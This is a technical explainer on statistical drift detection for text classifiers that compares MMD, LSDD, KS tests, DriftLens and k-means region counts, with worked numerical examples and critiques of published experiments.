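Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It needs a kernel, a function that is large for embeddings close together and small for those far apart, such as $k(z, w) = e^{-\lVert z-w\rVert^2/2h^2}$. Write $z$ and $z'$ for two random training embeddings and $w$ and $w'$ for two random production embeddings. Then

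$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E\,k(z, z') + \mathbb E\,k(w, w') - 2\,\mathbb E\,k(z, w)$$

If the two distributions are the same, texts are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. Suppose two training reviews lie at −2 and 2 on one axis, two production reviews both lie at 2, and $h$ is 2. Reviews at the same point have a kernel value of 1, and reviews four units apart have a value of 0.135. If each review also counts as a pair with itself, the average is 0.568 within the training set, 1 within the production set, and 0.568 between the sets. The result is $0.568 + 1 - 2 \times 0.568 = 0.432$.

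Whether 0.432 is large depends on the data, so one usually runs a permutation test. The test pools the two sets, then repeatedly splits the texts at random into two new sets of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give an MMD at least as large as that of the original two sets.

The kernel width matters as much as it does in kernel density estimation. If $h$ is very large, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is approximately $\lVert\mu_z - \mu_w\rVert^2/h^2$, where $\mu_z$ and $\mu_w$ are the average training and production embeddings. The test then detects little except a change in the average embedding.

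Least-squares density difference (LSDD) instead estimates

$$\int \big(p(z) - q(z)\big)^2\, dz$$

where $p$ is the density of training embeddings and $q$ the density of production embeddings. Fitting two density models and subtracting them would be risky, because their errors could add up. LSDD fits one function $g$, a weighted sum of kernels, directly to the difference $p - q$ by minimising

$$\int g(z)^2\,dz - 2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(z_i) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(w_i)\right)$$

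The two sums are the averages of $g$ over the $n$ training texts and the $m$ production texts. In practice, people also add a penalty on large weights so that $g$ doesn't fit the noise. The fitted $g$ is positive where texts are less common in production than in training, and negative where they are more common.

### Why multivariate tests did better

In *Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings*, Feldhans, Wilke and colleagues (2021) compared such tests on Amazon film reviews and tweets about the 2020 US election. According to their code repository, EML4U's *Drift Detector Comparison*, they embedded the texts with BERT and with a simpler model based on doc2vec, which learns a vector for each document. Some experiments compare two samples from the same distribution, which should not cause an alarm. Others compare different classes or add varying amounts of artificial drift.

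MMD and LSDD outperformed KS tests on single coordinates, and detectors worked better on embeddings with fewer dimensions. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the embeddings have 32 uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviation 1, each set contains 1,000 texts, and drift moves the mean of every coordinate by 0.05. Testing each mean separately, with the Bonferroni correction, detects the drift 48% of the time. Summing the squared differences between the means and testing the total detects it 97% of the time, because the small shifts accumulate.

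If the whole shift were in a single coordinate, at 0.28 standard deviations, the separate tests would detect it 99.9% of the time and the total 97% of the time. So the advantage of multivariate tests depends on drift spreading over many coordinates, which seems likely for embeddings because single coordinates seldom have meaning by themselves. KS tests can still be good enough. Abdelwahab, Martens and colleagues report in *Investigation of Drift Detection for Clinical Text Classification* (2023) that both MMD and KS detected changes in drug reviews from a limited number of texts.

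Extra dimensions make drift harder to detect because they add noise. If the 32 shifted coordinates are part of a 768-dimensional embedding whose other coordinates don't change, the test on the total detects the drift only 27% of the time. Removing dimensions helps only if the drift remains. A random linear projection from 768 dimensions to 32 keeps on average a twenty-fourth of the squared shift, so the detection rate would be about 8%, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. The results are better for real BERT vectors, in which a few directions have most of the variance, but they still depend on whether the drift lies in those directions.

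### A test on film reviews in Alibi Detect

Seldon's IMDB tutorial shows how to run such a test. It cuts each review to 100 tokens, combines the outputs of BERT's last eight layers into a 768-dimensional embedding, and reduces that to 32 dimensions with an untrained autoencoder (an encoder whose weights are random). It then runs KS tests and an MMD test with 100 permutations, both at a 5% significance level.

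Besides changing the share of negative reviews, the tutorial creates drift by overwriting one or five tokens in each of the 1,000 reference reviews with "fantastic", "good", "bad" or "horrible". This is a good example of drift that is detectable only in a batch, because one film review with an extra "fantastic" is ordinary but a thousand in a row are not.

The example is also artificially clean, because the altered reviews are copies of the reference reviews and differ only in the overwritten tokens. A real batch of new reviews would also differ by chance. Random variation in the permutations also makes borderline results unreliable. If the true p-value is 5%, an estimate from 100 permutations has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so running the test twice can give opposite results.

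The tutorial repeats the KS test with embeddings from a small sentiment network trained for two epochs. Seldon found this version less sensitive than the BERT version and attributes the difference to how much better BERT represents the meaning of the reviews.

### DriftLens fits a Gaussian to every window

MMD compares texts pair by pair, which gets slow when the training set is large. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) introduces DriftLens, a detector that avoids this. It splits production data into windows of a fixed size and fits a Gaussian to each one. It then measures how far one Gaussian is from another, rather than how far a single text is from a Gaussian, as Mahalanobis distance does.

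The embeddings come from the classifier itself. For text, Greco and colleagues take the first token's vector from the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa. DriftLens fits one Gaussian to all the training embeddings and one for each predicted label, then does the same for each window of production texts. It can group production texts by label because it uses the classifier's predictions, not the correct labels.

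A window of 1,000 texts is too small to estimate a 768-dimensional covariance matrix reliably, especially once the texts are divided by label. DriftLens therefore first applies principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training embeddings vary most. In the text experiments, it kept 150 directions for the overall Gaussian and 75 for each label's Gaussian. This could discard useful information, because Podolskiy and colleagues argued that in fine-tuned embeddings, unfamiliar texts stand out in the directions where training texts vary least.

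The distance between the baseline Gaussian $b$ and the window Gaussian $w$ is the Fréchet distance:

$$\mathrm{FDD}(b, w) = \lVert \mu_b - \mu_w\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_b + \Sigma_w - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_b\Sigma_w}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension the formula reduces to $(\mu_b-\mu_w)^2 + (\sigma_b-\sigma_w)^2$, so it measures changes in both the centre and the spread. With more dimensions it also measures changes in correlation. For the two coordinates whose correlation dropped from 0.9 to 0, the distance is 0.61, although each coordinate on its own looks the same as before.

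The next table applies the formula to the picture with round clouds, without reducing dimensions and assuming that the classifier labels every review correctly.

| Production window | All texts | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only favourable insurance reviews | 5.53 | 0 | no texts |
| Ordinary mix, with one text in ten a favourable dress review | 0.57 | 1.23 | 0 |

In the first window, the missing complaints show up in the overall distance, while the favourable reviews look normal. In the second, the dress reviews make up 18% of the texts labelled favourable, so they affect the favourable Gaussian more than the overall one. An engineer could tell from the second row which texts to read first.

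Two Gaussians with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, even if the data they were fitted to are distributed differently. The overall Gaussian in this picture is centred on (0, 0), where few reviews lie. If lukewarm reviews with the same overall mean and covariance replaced all the insurance reviews, the overall distance would still be zero.

### The threshold for a window

Even without drift, a window's mean and covariance differ from the baseline by chance, and they differ more when the window is small. DriftLens therefore draws 10,000 random windows from held-out test texts, each the same size as the windows used in production, and computes their distances from the baseline. It discards the largest 1% of these distances and uses the largest remaining one as the threshold. It repeats this for each label.

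This is a quantile threshold like the one for single texts, with an intended false-alarm rate of 1% per window. A team that monitored three labels and the overall distance would have four chances of a false alarm in each window. Greco and colleagues use the overall distance to test whether a window has drifted and the label distances to describe the drift.

### DriftLens on text

Greco and colleagues tested windows containing known shares of drifted text. In AG News, the classifier was trained on world, business and sports news, and the drifted texts were about science and technology. In a collection of biographies, it was trained on only female nurses and only men in five other occupations, such as professor and physician. The drifted biographies reversed the genders. The other two tests used newsgroup posts. The drifted posts were about recreation in one test, and about cars and motorcycles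 in the other, where the training set included baseball and hockey.

The table gives the percentage of windows that each detector flagged when 0%, 5% and 10% of the texts had drifted. All windows contain 1,000 texts, and the classifier is BERT.

| Drifted texts | MMD | KS | LSDD | DriftLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology news | 0 / 0 / 83 | 1 / 3 / 95 | 0 / 0 / 83 | 0 / 98 / 100 |
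| Biographies with reversed genders | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 22 / 100 | 0 / 1 / 100 | 2 / 96 / 100 |
| Posts on recreation | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 39 / 65 / 93 | 16 / 78 / 100 |
| Posts on cars and motorcycles | 52 / 89 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 1 / 41 | 2 / 63 / 100 |

When 50 of the 1,000 news articles in a window had drifted, DriftLens detected the drift nearly every time, while MMD and LSDD never did. DriftLens had the best combined score in 15 of the 17 tests, which also covered images and audio. Once the embeddings were available, it took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop.

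The comparison is probably unfair to the other detectors, though, because they used training texts as their reference. A fine-tuned classifier often separates its training texts more cleanly than new ones, so the embeddings of training and production texts can differ without any drift, and a two-sample test correctly detects that difference. This would explain why KS flagged every undrifted window of newsgroup posts, where the first classifier had only 5,080 training posts and made far more errors than the AG News classifier. DriftLens also uses training texts for its baseline, but its threshold comes from held-out texts and so allows for the difference. Giving the other tests a held-out reference set would be an easy fix.

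The windows also contained equal numbers of undrifted texts from each class, which removes the chance variation in class proportions that a permutation test allows for. This could explain why MMD flagged no undrifted news windows, despite a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. A real insurer gets more complaints in some weeks than in others, so every detector's results could differ there.

DriftLens flagged 16% of undrifted windows in the recreation test, instead of the intended 1%. It sampled all 10,000 of its windows from the same 3,387 test posts, and drawing more windows from those posts can't show how much other posts would differ from them.

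Greco and colleagues also tested whether the distance follows the amount of drift over time by increasing the drifted share by one percentage point per window. The rank correlation between share and distance averaged 0.99 over all the text, image and audio tests. The distance is therefore useful for seeing whether drift is growing, but not for estimating the damage, because the experiments didn't compare it with the classifier's accuracy. Texts from a new class are always mislabeled, while the classifier could still get many of the reversed biographies right because their correct labels are among those it can predict.

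To help people interpret an alarm, DriftLens clusters the flagged window's embeddings with k-means and shows the texts nearest each cluster's centre. If the classifier has been labelling science articles "business", a cluster of them should appear under that label. Annotators can then decide whether to add a class or collect more examples of an existing one.

### Counting texts by region

k-means can also detect drift, without a Gaussian. It assigns each training embedding to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats. This resembles expectation-maximisation, except that each text belongs wholly to one cluster. The final centres divide the embedding space into $k$ regions, and a monitoring team can compare the share of texts in each region from month to month. The regions replace the little squares of the first section.

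Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the shares. If $a$ is the list of shares in one period, $b$ the list in another, and $c$ the average of the two lists, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(a, b) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, c) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, c)$$

Suppose the insurance reviews fall into four regions, on claims, prices, staff and the website, with training shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The next month, the website crashes often, and the shares are 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%. The divergence is 0.0105. It would average about 0.0004 in a month of 1,000 independent reviews without drift, so the change is clear. The only share that grew is that of the website reviews, which doubled.

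Region counts can miss new kinds of text because every text is assigned to some region, however far it lies from the centre. With centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), favourable dress reviews at (2, 4) count as favourable insurance reviews, and unfavourable ones at (−2, 4) count as complaints. A month of dress reviews with the usual mix of praise and complaint would leave both shares at 50%, even though the Fréchet distance would be 16. But region counts could detect the lukewarm reviews that the overall Fréchet distance missed, provided $k$ is large enough for the middle to have its own region.

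A good embedding matters here because k-means can form separate regions only for subjects that the embedding places apart. If website complaints are scattered among complaints about claims, doubling the number of website complaints may hardly change any region's share of the texts.

### Three years of production text

All the drift so far in this section was artificial. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) tested MMD on about three years of production text at Amazon. The classifier decides whether a sentence is about shopping, such as searching for an item or checking its price. It uses BERT embeddings and was trained on about 800,000 labelled examples.

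For each month, Khaki and colleagues estimated the classifier's performance and the drift between the development data and that month's text. The classifier tended to perform worse in months with more drift. Drift had a correlation of 0.769 with the classifier's loss and −0.652 with its AUC, which is the same metric as AUROC but here measures how well the classifier separates shopping sentences from others. This evidence is the most directly relevant to an insurer because nobody chose the drifted texts for the test.

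The relationship between drift and AUC is too weak for drift to replace labels. A straight line through the monthly values would explain about 43% of the variation in AUC. Drift also rose over the three years while performance fell, and any two quantities with opposite trends are negatively correlated. Khaki and colleagues don't report a comparison of month-to-month changes in drift and performance, or a count of how many alarms from a threshold set in the first year preceded a later loss of accuracy. Either test would help check whether drift gives useful warnings.

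The published algorithm pools training and production texts, repeatedly resamples them at random, and computes the MMD between the two halves of each resample. Both halves come from the same mixture, so these values should show how much MMD varies without drift. The algorithm nevertheless returns their median as its estimate of drift, instead of the MMD between the original sets. The reported drift does rise over time, so the code behind the results may differ from the printed version.

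In a second experiment, Khaki and colleagues used the drift estimates to choose training data. They compared one month of production text with the training set of a model that interprets users' requests, selected the texts responsible for the most drift, and had a larger model label them. Retraining on these texts lowered the rate at which the model wrongly accepted requests from 73.15% to 59.68%, on a test set made up only of such mistakes. Using clustering to select production texts with patterns absent from the training data lowered it to 61.85%. They don't report results for adding the same number of random production texts, so much of the improvement could come from just having recent data.

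They also compared encoders by changing the proportions of two classes in news articles and Yelp reviews. Two BERT models and two sentence transformers performed similarly, though the sentence transformers and the larger models tended to respond sooner. The choice of encoder mattered less for this simple change in proportions than in Xiao and Fan's tests on single texts.

### Tweets during the pandemic

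Bansal and Gangwani studied faster changes. They ran three pretrained sentiment classifiers on 9,874 tweets from the first half of 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and on 2,405 Reddit posts from around the US election that year. People had labelled the sentiment of each text. Accuracy averaged 73.2% on the tweets and 80.9% on the posts, with maximum drops of 23.4% and 15.6%.

They then compared embedding methods with four measures based on the classifier's output. The first is the share of the day's texts that get the most common label. The second is the standard deviation of the confidence divided by its mean. The third is how often consecutive texts get different labels. The fourth is the average confidence multiplied by the entropy of the labels. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally common.

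| Method | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|
| Distance between average word-count vectors | 75% |
| Distance between average all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings | 25% |
| MMD on embeddings | 75% |
| Share of texts per cluster | 75% |
| Bansal and Gangwani's method | 100% |

The low result for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the encoder in the deployed DetAIL, is a reason not to compare only average embeddings. But the table isn't good evidence that confidence beats embeddings. Bansal and Gangwani don't define the detection rate, and its steps of 25 points suggest that it rests on as few as four cases. They give the 23.4% drop in accuracy as the sensitivity of their own method, but nobody could calculate that drop in production without labels. They also report no false-alarm rate for periods without drift, so a method that always raised an alarm could have scored 100% too.

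Measures based on predicted labels can also raise an alarm when the classifier gets every review right. If a storm doubles the share of complaints, for example, the share of the most common label changes. The embeddings change too, so an alarm from either kind of measure doesn't show whether customers' opinions have changed or the classifier is failing.

The accuracy figures may overstate the instability. Over six months, 9,874 tweets average about 54 a day. If the classifier's underlying accuracy were constant at 73%, its measured accuracy on 54 tweets would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the worst of 180 days would be about 16 points below average by chance. If Bansal and Gangwani took their maximum over single days, much of the 23.4% could be noise.

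The paper says that falls in confidence correlated strongly with falls in accuracy, but the only correlation it reports, −0.824, is between confidence and entropy. The p-value of 0.023 implies that this correlation was calculated from about seven data points. Accuracy fell during both events, but the paper doesn't report when each embedding method raised its alarms, so it isn't clear that the alarms coincided with the falls.
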